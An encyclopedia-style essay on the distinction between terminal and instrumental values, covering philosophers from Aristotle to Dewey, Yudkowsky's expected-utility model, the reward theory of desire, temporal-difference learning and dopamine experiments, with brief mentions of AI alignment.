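# Terminal and Instrumental Values in Human Psychology, and the Learning Accounts That Question the Split

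## What terminal and instrumental values are

People want some things for what they lead to and other things for themselves. A nurse takes extra shifts to earn money for a deposit on a house, and wants the house because it would make family life more comfortable. If asked why the family's comfort matters, the nurse may have no further answer. In the usual terminology, the shifts, the money and the house are instrumental values, and the family's comfort is a terminal value. Older writers speak of means and ends, and many philosophers write "final" or "intrinsic" instead of "terminal". Philosophers, psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence disagree about whether the human mind contains both kinds of value or whether people draw the distinction afterwards, when they explain themselves.

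A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake. An instrumental value is something a person wants because of what they expect it to lead to. An instrumental want depends on both a belief that one thing will bring about another and a want for that other thing. If either goes away, the instrumental want should too. For example, a nurse who wants extra shifts only to save for a house should stop wanting them if the hospital stops paying for them or if the nurse inherits a house.

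In *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagines someone who wants to give penicillin to a sister with pneumonia. That want is instrumental, since it would vanish if the drug were going to kill her. Wanting the sister to live seems terminal, yet it also depends on consequences in a way, because nobody would save her if her recovery caused a black hole to swallow the Earth. Common sense still counts her life as something the person wants for itself. A terminal want can be outweighed by a stronger one, but it needs no further benefit in order to exist. The right test is therefore whether any want for a thing remains once its good results are removed, since adding terrible results tests only how strong the want is.

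One object can attract both kinds of want. The nurse may take the shifts for the pay and also like the work.

The philosophical term "intrinsic value" belongs to a separate debate about what is good, as opposed to what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) defines it as the value a thing has "in itself" or "for its own sake", as if the two phrases were interchangeable. Korsgaard's *Two distinctions in goodness* (1983) argued that they are not, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen's *A Distinction in Value* (1999) set out the difference. A thing has intrinsic value if its value depends on its internal properties, and final value if it is valuable as an end. A wedding ring may be dear to its owner for its own sake because of the marriage, not because of anything in the metal. The psychological question concerns only ends and means, and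 it leaves open whether an end is worth having. A miser who wants money for itself may be making a mistake. The psychologist Milton Rokeach used "terminal" and "instrumental" in another sense, to sort survey answers into desirable states of life and desirable ways of behaving.

### Ends and means in philosophy

In Book I of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle arranged human pursuits in chains like the nurse's. Bridle-makers serve riders, riders serve generals, and generals aim at victory. At each step, people pursue the lower end for the sake of the higher one. Aristotle argued that such a chain must stop somewhere, because if people chose everything for the sake of something else, the chain would never end and desire would be "empty and vain".

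That is a reason to think each chain has a last link, but not that all chains share the same one. Aristotle named happiness as the end of them all on the further ground that people always choose it for itself and never for anything else. At the other extreme, he classed wealth and flutes as mere instruments. In between he put honour, pleasure, reason and virtue, which people would choose even "if nothing resulted from them" but also choose in the hope of being happy. His version of the split therefore already allows wants to be terminal and instrumental at once.

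Some two thousand years later, Hume made the argument through a series of questions in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. A man asked why he exercises answers that he wants to keep his health. Asked why he wants health, he answers that sickness is painful. Asked why he hates pain, he can give no reason. He might instead say that he needs health for his work, work for money, and money for pleasure, but he can give no reason for wanting pleasure either. Hume concluded that "something must be desirable on its own account". He thought that these final ends come from feeling. People use reason to work out what leads to what, but only feeling makes any of it matter to them, and someone indifferent to an end would be just as indifferent to the means.

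This regress argument is weaker evidence about the mind than it seems. Wants could form a loop, as when a person works to pay for a gym and goes to the gym to stay fit for work. A defender of Aristotle can reply that a loop gives nobody a good reason to enter it, but people might be motivated by bad reasons. Hume's evidence also consists of a man's replies to questions, and the last reason someone can give may not be the source of their motivation.

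Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1863), described how means turn into ends. Money is at first no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", and its worth lies only in what it buys. People come to want money itself because they associate it with those purchases. He observed that the desire to possess money is often stronger than the desire to use it, and keeps growing as the wants that money once served fade. Power and fame also become ends in this way, but money is a clearer example because power and fame seem to give some immediate pleasure of their own. Mill cared most about virtue, which people may first practice to gain pleasure or escape pain and later come to love for its own sake.

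Mill also held that people desire nothing except happiness, so he counted money and virtue as parts of happiness once people love them for themselves. Moore (1903), in *Hedonism*, saw a "naked and glaring contradiction" in this, because people who desire money in itself desire something other than pleasure. His objection counts against Mill's hedonism, but not against Mill's observation that people can come to desire money for itself.

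Mill also described habits that are easy to mistake for acquired ends. People can keep pursuing something out of habit alone after they no longer desire it for itself, sometimes against their own deliberate preference. A retired shopkeeper who still counts every penny may love money, or may just be counting out of habit.

The American philosopher John Dewey objected to the idea that ends lie beyond the actions that lead to them. "Means and ends are two names for the same reality", Dewey (1922) wrote in *Human Nature and Conduct*. For Dewey, an end is a series of acts considered together, like an army, and the means are the same acts considered one at a time, like its individual soldiers and officers. His example is a man with bad posture. If the man thinks only about standing straight, he falls back on the habit he wants to lose. He has to find an unfamiliar movement and make that his end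 for the time being.

In Dewey's account, ends are also temporary. When a sailor reaches the harbour he was steering for, his arrival begins another activity as much as it finishes the voyage. Dewey observed that people set up targets to give their shooting more purpose, rather than starting to shoot because targets existed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy* uses the example of a walker to show how means can affect the worth of an end. The walker is heading for a lake and comes to a deep ditch. The only log that would span it is narrow at one end and the walker has poor balance, so the lake begins to look less attractive. Alone, this example shows only that drawbacks can outweigh a want, as in the case of the black hole. Dewey makes the bolder claim that thinking about means changes the want itself. For example, a man who has always bought cheap, durable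 suits now needs one for job interviews, and while choosing it he comes to value style more than before.

Dewey accepted that deliberation has to stop at something a person simply holds dear, but thought the person might well question that same thing on another occasion. This is compatible with Hume's interview, which needs only a last answer each time, but not with a permanent list of ends that a person consults whenever they make a choice.

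### Dependence, origin and storage

The word "terminal" conflates three questions. The first is about dependence, or whether a person would still want the thing if it led to nothing else. The second is about origin, or whether the person came to want it through wanting something else. The third is about storage, or whether the brain keeps different kinds of record for ends and means. Aristotle's remark about honour and pleasure answers the question of dependence, while Mill's story about money answers the question of origin and then, separately, that of dependence. Neither philosopher had a way to investigate how the brain stores ends and means.

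The desire for money can be classified differently by origin and by dependence. People aren't born wanting money but learn to want it through the food, warmth and toys it buys, so the desire is instrumental by origin. Whether it is instrumental by dependence probably varies from person to person. If money no longer bought anything, the nurse would stop caring about the savings account, but Mill's lover of money might still want money. This second case is uncertain because Mill relied on observing people and had no controlled test. Someone who hoards money in old age may fear illness or enjoy the standing that wealth brings, in which case money is still a means to something else.

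Yudkowsky fears that the brain does not "strongly type" the distinction between terminal and instrumental values when it stores them. The phrase comes from programming, where it means keeping two kinds of data formally apart, as the idealised decision system in the same essay does. His evidence is that, on introspection, "we should ban guns" and "we should save lives" do not feel like different kinds of belief, though the first is usually a means to the second. This is thin evidence, since the brain could store the two differently without their feeling different.

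Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who took up running to lose weight may keep running for its own sake after losing it, so a value that began as instrumental need not still depend on its original goal. Knowing that a value does depend on a further goal also doesn't show how the brain stores it. If a nurse drops extra shifts the day they stop paying, the nurse's brain may have stored the shifts as a means, or it may have used a single store of value estimates and the knowledge that the pay had stopped to work out that the shifts were now pointless. If the nurse keeps volunteering for a few weeks, the shifts may have become an end, but the nurse may also be acting out of habit or on an estimate of their worth that has not yet been updated. A fair test of dependence must therefore wait until the person knows the reward is gone and has had time to adjust.

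The inference also fails in the other direction. Even if neuroscientists found that the brain rates food, money and friendship on a single scale, people could still want them for different reasons, just as customers want hammers and paintings for different reasons even if a shop lists their prices in one column.

### Reward, value functions and planning

Much of the modern argument about storage uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science that studies learning by trial and error and grew partly out of research on animals. Reward is the signal that marks how good the present moment is. It is a number in a computer program and presumably some activity in the brain in an animal. Reward in this technical sense is different from pleasure, which may accompany the signal, and from a prize, which may trigger it.

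A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. This value can differ sharply from the immediate reward. Standing in a queue at a bakery brings no immediate reward, but its value is high because bread usually follows. A fourth drink may bring plenty of immediate reward but have a low value because of the hangover the next morning. The learner forms these estimates from experience, repeatedly adjusting its estimate for one moment towards the reward and estimated value it finds at the next. A program that learns noughts and crosses in this way stores an estimate of its chance of winning from every position on the board. It receives reward only when a game ends, but after many games it steers towards certain half-finished positions because wins have often followed from them.

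A learner can use such knowledge in two ways. It can look up a cached value, a stored estimate of worth, and act on it without working out the consequences again. Or it can use model-based planning, which means predicting an action's results with a learned model of the world and judging the action by them. Strong chess players do both, reading ahead through replies and counter-replies but also seeing at a glance that a position is good. Looking up a cached value is faster than planning, but the value can be out of date, while planning can respond to new information at once.

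This difference affects how closely an instrumental value depends on the goal it serves. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, someone pockets the car keys to drive to the supermarket for chocolate, then hears on the radio that an earthquake has destroyed all the chocolate there. A person who plans takes the keys out again, because the trip would no longer get them chocolate. A creature that relied entirely on cached values would keep reaching for the keys until enough disappointing trips had lowered the stored value, so for a while it would seem to an onlooker to want the keys for their own sake.

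The technical term "value" covers both ends and means, so reward and the value function do not correspond exactly to terminal and instrumental value. They are similar in that estimates of future reward would have no purpose if there were no reward. But reward is a signal inside the learner, while the nurse wants a comfortable family. The nurse has also learned over years what a comfortable family is like and how good it is to have one, so the brain may well hold a learned estimate for that end, just as it does for money.

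Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, took up the question because anyone who wants a machine to serve human values must know what kind of thing those values are. If people have a settled list of ends, a machine could in principle learn the list and look for better means. If they have many learned estimates that shift with experience, there is no list to copy, and the designer has to decide which estimates count and from what point in a person's life. People cannot simply report which of these they have. In Yudkowsky's view, they can recover their own ends only through "error-prone projects of cognitive archaeology", for instance by asking themselves whether they would still do one thing if it no longer brought about another. This is the dependence test done in imagination, and the answer is a prediction about oneself, which may be wrong.

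## The view that ends and means are separate kinds of value

Introspection is a poor way to tell ends from means, but someone who believes in a clean split can instead describe a decision maker that could never confuse the two, and then ask how closely people resemble it. Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes such a decision maker using the example of the sister with pneumonia.

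### A decision maker with four parts

The decision maker has a list of outcomes (the sister lives or dies) and a list of actions (give her penicillin or don't). A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, here 1 if she lives and 0 if she dies. A conditional probability function represents the decision maker's beliefs about what each action would lead to, here a 0.9 chance that she lives with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it.

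To choose, the system takes each outcome an action might have, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the results. The total is the action's expected utility:

EU(action) = sum over all outcomes of U(outcome) × P(outcome, given the action)

Giving penicillin scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. Withholding it scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3, so the system gives her the drug.

The utility function contains only ends, so it doesn't include penicillin. The drug is worth giving because of what the system believes about it. If the system came to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, the two probabilities might swap. Withholding the drug would then score 0.9, and the system would no longer favor giving it, even though the utility function had not changed. If the ends changed instead, so that the sister's survival had a utility of 0, both actions would score 0 however well the drug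 worked.

Utility and expected utility are both numbers, but they measure different things. Yudkowsky used the difference to answer the old claim that everyone is selfish. In his example, a philosopher says that a mother helps her son only because it makes her happy. When someone objects that a mother may die pushing her son out of the path of a truck, the philosopher replies that she must have attached more importance to that choice. The original claim was about utility, meaning which futures the mother counts as good, but the reply is about the expected utility of her action. An expected utility maximizer always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, whether it cares about itself or about others, so the reply doesn't support the claim that she is selfish. The mother does have to imagine her son alive to pursue that outcome, but her goal is for him to live, not for her to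 imagine it.

In its simplest form, the system has no instrumental values because each action leads directly to an outcome. Instrumental values appear once the model includes the events in between. If being in the car reliably leads to reaching the supermarket, however the driver got in, a planner can treat being in the car as a target and work out how to reach it. This is much easier than comparing every possible sequence of movements from the sofa to the supermarket. For Yudkowsky, instrumental value is only this shortcut, and a sensible planner drops it wherever the regularity fails. For example, a planner wouldn't get into the car by ripping off the door with a steam shovel, because being in the car would then no longer reliably lead to reaching the supermarket.

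Ends and means also differ in how their values add up. Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences*, an entry in an online reference work, points out that one can judge an event's terminal value from the event itself, whereas its instrumental value depends on what it leads to. Adding up instrumental values therefore counts the same good several times. If the sister will die unless someone drives to the pharmacy, buys the penicillin and injects it, each step is worth as much as her life. Adding the three steps to her survival gives a total of four lives when only one is saved.

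Separating ends from means is also useful in arguments. Two people who disagree about whether a gun ban would reduce crime may both want less crime, in which case evidence could settle the matter. Yudkowsky thought that people in such disputes too readily conclude that their opponents have monstrous ends. Other disputes are about ends, and facts about consequences may not resolve them.

### How closely people resemble it

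People often behave like this system when they are following a plan they have just made. In the chocolate example, the wants to drive, to get into the car and to carry the keys all disappear at once, but the want for chocolate survives, and the person phones for a chocolate pizza instead. Taking away the end removes the wants for the means, but blocking the means leaves the end in place. This asymmetry is good behavioural evidence for a split between ends and means.

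However, the same asymmetry appears between any two neighbouring links in the chain. If the keys are missing, the person still wants to drive and looks for the spare set, so driving is like an end in relation to the keys and like a means in relation to the chocolate. The asymmetry shows that people keep track of which want serves which, but it does not show that the want at the top is a different kind of thing from the ones below it. The want for chocolate may itself serve a want for pleasure or comfort.

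The plan in this example is also only minutes old. Someone who has pursued a means for thirty years may not drop it so easily, and psychologists have tested whether well-practised actions persist when their rewards become worthless.

Yudkowsky doubted that the brain keeps ends and means apart, and he did not offer the four-part system as a description of the brain. He thought people probably don't even store the whole history of how they came by their values. Someone who wants a gun ban to reduce crime may need a moment to notice that less crime is also a means to longer and happier lives.

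The system is therefore an ideal. It gives a precise meaning to the claim that someone wants a thing only as a means, and it explains why it is a mistake to keep pursuing a means that no longer leads to the end. Whether anything in the brain corresponds to the utility function is a question for psychology and neuroscience.

### Reward as the mark of an end

Reinforcement learning suggests one way the brain could separate ends from means. The brain's reward signal could serve as the utility function, and its learned estimates of future reward could serve as expected utility. An end would then be whatever triggers reward, and a means would be whatever the brain has learned to value because reward tends to follow it. For example, eating bread would be an end, and queuing at the bakery would be a means. One attraction of this proposal is that neuroscientists can look for both quantities, but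 it is difficult to decide what counts as reward.

If only innate circuits produce reward, by detecting things like sweetness, warmth and relief from pain, then the line between ends and means is sharp, but it misclassifies some ends as means. No innate circuit detects that a daughter is doing well in another city. Her father's delight at the news must depend on learning, so his care for her would count as a means to something those circuits do detect.

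The view that people value only innate rewards for their own sake is hard to square with how parents behave. Many buy life insurance, which pays out only after they die, when they can no longer receive any reward. Buying the policy may relieve a father's worry today, but he worries because he cares what happens to his daughter, so the relief cannot explain the care. A defender could add a baby's smile to the list of innate rewards, since evolution may well have made it rewarding. But a smile is only a sign that a child is well, and few parents would accept a steady supply of convincing fake smiles in place of the child's wellbeing.

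If learned concerns can also be ends, the father's care for his daughter counts as an end, as it should, but the innate signal no longer explains why. His interest in his bank balance is also learned, but it may be only a means. The dependence test could separate the two, but a defender who relies on it gives up the claim that the brain marks ends with a distinct signal.

### The reward theory of desire

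One way out of this dilemma is to say that the reward system can acquire new rewards. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder set out a theory of this kind in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and developed it with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). As Pober (2024) explains in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, they hold that to want something for its own sake is to "constitute" it as a reward. Something is a reward, in their sense, if it triggers the type of learning that makes a person more likely to repeat what they just did.

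In their example, an inexperienced dancer called Juan takes a step back to match his partner, and she smiles. If his brain responds with a positive learning signal, then he wanted her to smile, or wanted something the smile indicated, such as her approval.

The theory can answer a puzzle about habit. Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he comes across, though he gets no pleasure from it and can give no reason for it. If wanting something were just a tendency to bring it about, this man would want the radios on, which seems wrong. Arpaly and Schroeder can deny that he wants them on, because a bare tendency to act does not make the result a reward. The same answer would cover the people Mill described, who keep pursuing something out of habit after they have stopped desiring it.

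Arpaly and Schroeder separate intrinsic desires from instrumental ones and add a third kind, realizer desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) explains the difference with someone who wants to shout at a drunk in the street but would rather hold back. If they want to hold back so that nobody throws rocks at the window, the desire is instrumental. If they want to hold back because they want to be a tolerant person, the desire is a realizer desire, since holding back is an instance of tolerance rather than a means to it. For Arpaly and Schroeder, instrumental and realizer desires are "mere manifestations" of intrinsic desires combined with beliefs. Their account is very close to the four-part system, except that the reward system now supplies the ends.

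Schroeder also explained how someone could learn a new end. A baby wants a full stomach and a dry bottom for their own sake, and its mother's presence often comes just before both. A baby that notices this will want its mother as a means. Whether or not it notices, reward learning will also tend to make it want her presence for its own sake. That desire is instrumental by origin but terminal by dependence. The father's care for his grown daughter could likewise be both learned and an end. The theory therefore avoids the dilemma, provided there is some way to tell whether something has become a reward or only predicts one.

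Pober's main objection concerns this boundary. The reward system continually calculates how much reward a person is receiving now and how much they can expect next. Arpaly and Schroeder identify desires with the part that registers received reward. Pober thinks they chose the wrong part and offers two cases. Marge is disgusted by the idea of frog legs, eats some to be polite, and loves them. Homer loved Milky Way bars as a child. As an adult, he buys one and his mouth waters as he unwraps it, but he finds it far too sweet. Arpaly and Schroeder's theory implies that Marge had wanted frog legs all along and that Homer had not wanted a Milky Way since childhood, whereas most people would say the opposite in both cases.

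Arpaly and Schroeder reply that Marge may always have wanted things that taste like chicken without knowing that frog legs do. Homer, on their account, wanted a certain taste and wrongly believed that the bar would still provide it. As Pober concedes, people sometimes misjudge what they want, so the cases are not decisive.

The argument from timing is harder to answer. A desire typically moves someone to pursue a thing they don't yet have. The brain registers received reward only when the thing arrives, which is too late to explain why the person set out, but expected reward rises as soon as the person sees or thinks of the thing. Pober therefore proposes that to desire something is to expect it to be rewarding. This expectation need not be a conscious belief, and Homer's watering mouth is a better sign of it than anything he might say.

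Arpaly and Schroeder had considered this option but rejected it because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content and differ only in what a person should do with them. Someone might both believe and hope that tomorrow will be sunny in Boston. If the morning is grey, they should give up the belief, but if they owned a machine that controlled the weather, the hope would be a reason to switch it on. The philosopher Peter Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, goes further by treating a desire as a representation of an outcome with some pleasure built in. Such a desire can be incorrect because the pleasure represents how good the outcome would be for the creature's survival and reproduction, and may do so inaccurately.

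If Pober is right, the simple neural version of the split fails. Wanting an end would itself be a kind of prediction, like the learned estimates that were supposed to distinguish means from ends. The difference between intrinsic and instrumental desires could still be real, and Pober continues to use it, but nobody could find it by separating the reward a brain receives from the reward it expects.

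Another difficulty with the theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, is that it implies a creature unable to move or feel could want a sunny day if it could represent sunshine and learn from it in the right way. Arpaly and Schroeder can accept this because they treat desire the way scientists treat a natural substance, whose real nature may surprise people who know only its everyday effects.

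Addiction raises a more troubling problem for the theory in *In Praise of Desire*. Addictive drugs disturb the reward system, and an addict can want a drug intensely while getting little pleasure from it. According to the book's review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the theory seems to imply that addicts have very strong intrinsic desires for drugs, and so are as blameworthy as anyone else who acts on such desires. Yet people tend to judge a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine a little less harshly than one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder reply that habit and inflated expectations make an addict's craving stronger than the underlying desire. The reviewer was not convinced, and suspected that a craving is just how a strong, unsatisfied desire feels.

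The reviewer also questioned whether every end lies in the reward system. Rats without a working dopamine system will starve unless someone feeds or stimulates them, which suggests that dopamine is necessary for acting on desires, but not that the desires themselves lie in the reward system. The reviewer raised the possibility that some desires come from judgements about what would be best, and that these are the ones people rely on when they control themselves. If so, even a complete account of the reward system would leave out some human ends.

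### Values in the way people sort their options

The four-part system starts with a list of outcomes, and the reward theory identifies value only by what the brain treats as rewarding. But most decisions don't come with a list of outcomes. Someone planning a free Saturday might ask whether to work or rest, whether to stay in or go out, or how much to spend, and each question is likely to lead to a different plan. Some philosophers argue that these ways of dividing up the options are part of what a person values. If so, reward signals alone could not show everything a person cares about.

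A woman who grew up poor and is now rich might feel neither relief when she saves a small sum nor regret when she spends one, yet still divide a menu into cheap and expensive dishes. She would often order a different dinner from the one she would have chosen by asking whether she felt like fish or meat. Her old concern about money would still affect what she eats, although nothing she now finds rewarding would explain it.

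A defender of the reward view can reply that people sort their options in whatever way helps them get what they find rewarding. This is true of some machines. An engineer building a robot to deliver office post would decide what to reward and then give the robot the simplest map that lets it earn those rewards, perhaps a plan of the corridors. A cleaning robot for the same building would need a map showing where the floors were dirty, so the rewards would explain why each robot had the map it did.

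Some of the divisions people make seem to come from language rather than reward. Gerwien and von Stutterheim (2018) had French and German speakers watch videos and press a key whenever a new event began. French tends to use a new verb when a moving figure changes direction, and the French speakers were more likely than the German speakers to mark a new event at that point. People also store divisions in memory, and redrawing them after every change in what they care about would take a lot of effort, so a division can outlast the concern that produced it.

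On this argument, the rich woman is ambivalent about money and is not just reading menus badly. She could resolve the conflict by learning to sort dishes differently or by deciding that thrift still matters to her.

The argument is weakest where it infers a surviving value from an old way of sorting. The video experiment concerned movement, not anything the viewers cared about, and the woman's habit may be no more a value than the retired shopkeeper's penny-counting. Still, the four-part system leaves out whatever determines which outcomes go on the list, and that can change what a person does without being an end or a means.

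### Goals that have to leave room for other goals

The AI alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) defend the split without claiming anything about where the brain keeps its values. In *Instrumental Goals Are a Different and Friendlier Kind of Thing Than Terminal Goals*, they argue that ends and means differ in structure.

They imagine someone who wants only to bake one chocolate cake and would not mind if the oven melted ten minutes after the cake was done. There is no cocoa powder, so the person sets out to get some. A melted oven, broken eggs or spilt milk would now matter, because the cake still needs them. Unlike the goal of baking the cake, the goal of getting cocoa comes with unstated limits on what the person may damage along the way.

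In their next example, the baker is a chef who cares only about a restaurant's long-term success and bakes the cake because a customer ordered it. Baking the cake is now a means, which limits how the chef should go about it. The chef does not know what tomorrow's customers will order, so it makes sense not to waste ingredients or ruin tools that another dish might need. Other chefs are working too, so leftover eggs should go back where the others will look for them. Clean plates and counter space are useful for almost every dish. A chef who cared only about this cake would take them, but one baking it for the restaurant's sake leaves them free and may even wipe down a counter for someone else.

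Max Harms, who writes online as Raelifin, objected that these chefs cooperate because they share an end. Two people who know they want the same thing will tend to coordinate and keep each other informed, whether or not either wants it only as a means. The objection applies to the restaurant but not to the lone baker, who has nobody to cooperate with and still has to protect the eggs.

Applying the argument to people is harder, because nobody has only one end. A father who bakes purely for the love of it still doesn't want to burn down the kitchen, because he also wants a home. His goal therefore has limits even though it is terminal. Those limits come from his other ends and would remain if he gave up on the cake, whereas the limits on the cocoa errand come from the cake and would disappear with it. An onlooker who saw only two careful bakers could not tell which was which without applying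 the dependence test, which means finding out what happens when the cake no longer matters.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that means differ from ends, then ask whether a mind needs ends at all. A mind must handle subgoals anyway, so perhaps its highest goals could be of the same kind, each pursued without disturbing the resources that most other goals require. They suggest this as a design for AI systems that would avoid interfering with people. If such a mind is possible, Aristotle's chain would not need a special kind of want at the top.

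But limits that protect most other goals are useful only up to a point. A family might sell its car and give up holidays for two years so that one parent can retrain, deliberately making many of its other goals harder to reach. To judge whether the sacrifice is worth it, the family needs some idea of what it is for.

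## The view that learned reward predictions blur the two

Defenders of a clean split between ends and means have trouble saying where in the brain it lies, and some researchers doubt that it exists there. They think the brain learns the value of means and ends by the same process and stores those values in the same form. Their argument starts with temporal-difference learning, a method that the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed for machines and that neuroscientists later adopted as a theory of the brain.

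### How worth moves back from a reward

A temporal-difference learner stores a value for each situation, or state, that it can recognise, and it revises that value before the final outcome is known. Similarly, a cook who finds a sauce too salty halfway through cooking can lower their opinion of the recipe before anyone eats dinner.

Each time the learner moves from one state to the next, it calculates a reward prediction error, written δ:

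δ = r + γ × V(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is the reward received during the step, V is a stored value, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The first two terms add up to what the current state has turned out to offer. The last term is what the learner had expected of it. The learner then corrects its estimate by a fraction of the error:

new V(current state) = old V(current state) + α × δ

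The fraction α is the learning rate. At 1 the learner would discard its old estimate every time, and at 0 it would never learn.

Suppose a monkey hears a tone (cue A), then sees a light (cue B), then gets a squirt of juice worth 10. The learning rate is 0.5, γ is 1, so delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, and both cues start with a value of 0. On each trial, the monkey's brain revises the value of the tone when the light comes on, and the value of the light when the juice arrives or fails to arrive.

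On the first trial the tone gains no value, because the light that follows it is still worth 0. The juice is then completely unexpected, so the prediction error is 10 and the light's value rises by half of that, to 5. On the second trial the tone's value rises to 2.5, because the light is now worth 5. The juice exceeds the prediction by only 5 this time, so the light's value rises to 7.5. After the third trial the tone is worth 5 and the light 8.75. Value has spread back from the juice to the light and from the light to the tone, although the juice never came straight after the tone.

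Then the experimenter stops giving juice.

| Trial | Juice | Value of tone (A) afterwards | Value of light (B) afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 10 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 6.875 | 4.375 |
| 5 | 0 | 5.625 | 2.19 |
| 6 | 0 | 3.91 | 1.09 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.52 | 0.07 |

On the fourth trial the light comes on as usual after the tone. It is still worth 8.75 from the day before, which is 3.75 more than the tone, so the tone's value rises again, to 6.875. The juice then fails to arrive, and the light's value drops by half to 4.375. The tone therefore gains value on the first trial without juice. Its value starts to fall on the fifth trial, because the light that follows it has already lost value.

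A cached value can therefore outlast its payoff, and can even grow for a while after the payoff stops. The more steps there are between a cue and the reward, the more trials it takes for the cue's value to start falling. A monkey that planned, and knew that the juice had run out, would lose interest in both cues at once.

But the tone's cached value does not last. By the tenth trial it is about 0.5 and still falling. Temporal-difference learning on its own does not turn a means into a lasting end, which is what Mill thought happened with money. It can produce something similar if the learner never finds the reward missing, because the learner revises a state's value only when it passes through that state. A miser who keeps banknotes in a drawer and never tries to spend them would not find out that shops had stopped accepting them.

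This account blurs terminal and instrumental value because the stored number doesn't show whether the light is valued for its own sake or as a means to something else. The light is worth 8.75 after three trials because juice has followed it. A different monkey might simply enjoy looking at the light, even if nothing followed it, and its brain could also store 8.75.

### Dopamine as the prediction error

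Brains seem to do something similar to these computer programs. A small group of neurons in the midbrain releases dopamine, a chemical messenger, into many other brain regions. The neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz and colleagues recorded from single dopamine neurons in monkeys that were learning to expect drops of juice after a light or a sound. At first the neurons fired in a burst when the juice arrived. After training, they fired when the cue came on and hardly responded to the juice. If the experimenters withheld the juice, the neurons fired less than usual at about the time it was due.

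In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this closely matches the temporal-difference error. In the example above, nothing predicts the tone, so its arrival produces an error equal to its current value. With enough training, both cues would have a value of 10. The tone would then produce an error of 10, the light and the juice would produce none, and a missing squirt of juice would produce an error of −10.

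Later experiments have repeated the central finding with other methods. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, trained mice with an odour that was followed by a drop of water three times out of four. They measured activity in dopamine fibres in the ventral striatum, a deep brain region important for learning about reward. Over five sessions, the dopamine response to the water shrank and the response to the odour grew.

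*The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual interpretation, in which a cue that predicts a reward takes on the reward's value and begins to attract behaviour itself. If that is right, a brain signal that first responded to something like an end comes to respond to a means.

Recordings cannot show that dopamine causes the learning, so several teams tested this with optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light. Tsai and colleagues, in *Phasic firing in dopaminergic neurons is sufficient for behavioral conditioning* (2009), stimulated dopamine neurons in bursts whenever mice were in one part of a box. The mice came to prefer that part, although they had found no food or drink there.

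Steinberg and colleagues went further in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013). An animal that already knows that one cue means sugar water usually learns little about a second cue presented alongside it, because the sugar water is no longer surprising. The team stimulated rats' dopamine neurons just as the expected sugar water arrived, and the rats did learn about the second cue, as they would have if the sugar water had been a surprise.

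Maes and colleagues (2020) tested the step from B to A by briefly silencing dopamine neurons at the start of a cue that already predicted food. A new cue that came before it then failed to gain its usual influence over the animals' behavior, as we would expect if the dopamine burst at the old cue passed value back to the new one.

Not every causal test supports the idea that dopamine assigns value. In *Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning*, Seitz, Hoang and colleagues (2022) presented a cue just after a reward instead of before it. The animals learned to associate the cue with both that particular reward and its absence. Silencing dopamine neurons at the transition from reward to cue abolished both associations. Seitz and colleagues concluded that dopamine errors are a general teaching signal rather than a value signal. If so, the brain may learn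 which means goes with which end as well as a single measure of worth.

### A rival account of the dopamine signal

*Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* (Jeong, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) argues that this dopamine signal is not a reward prediction error. In the paper's model, called "adjusted net contingency for causal relations" (ANCCR), when something important happens, an animal looks back in memory for whatever came before it more often than chance would explain. Dopamine marks the events whose causes are worth learning. It marks some events, such as tasting sugar, from birth, and it comes to mark a cue once the animal has learned that the cue causes something important.

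The two accounts predict the same results for most familiar experiments, so the team ran eleven tests in mice for which the predictions differ. In one, mice that had never taken part in an experiment received drops of sugar water at random times, twelve seconds apart on average. If dopamine signals a prediction error, the response should start high and then decline a little, because the drops are most surprising at the beginning. Instead, the dopamine response to the sugar grew with experience in every mouse, even though the mice had licked eagerly from the first drop.

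Another test resembled the example of the tone and the light, in which the light gains value a trial before the tone does. When mice learned a sequence of two cues followed by sugar water, their dopamine responses to both cues rose together and separated only later. The team also suppressed dopamine neurons from the second cue until the reward. They calculated that a temporal-difference learner would learn nothing under these conditions, but every mouse learned the task. This result is hard to reconcile with the findings of Maes and colleagues, though in their experiment the new cue led only to another cue and never to food.

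In the test most directly relevant to means and ends, the reward stopped. The mice stopped licking in response to the cue, but the cue kept producing a dopamine response long afterwards. Under temporal-difference learning, the cue's value should have faded along with the behaviour.

Jeong and colleagues acknowledged an important limit to their case. A temporal-difference model's predictions depend on how the animal divides its experience into states, for instance whether it treats the wait between trials as a state with its own value. They had tested the conventional assumptions about these states and could not rule out that others would fit.

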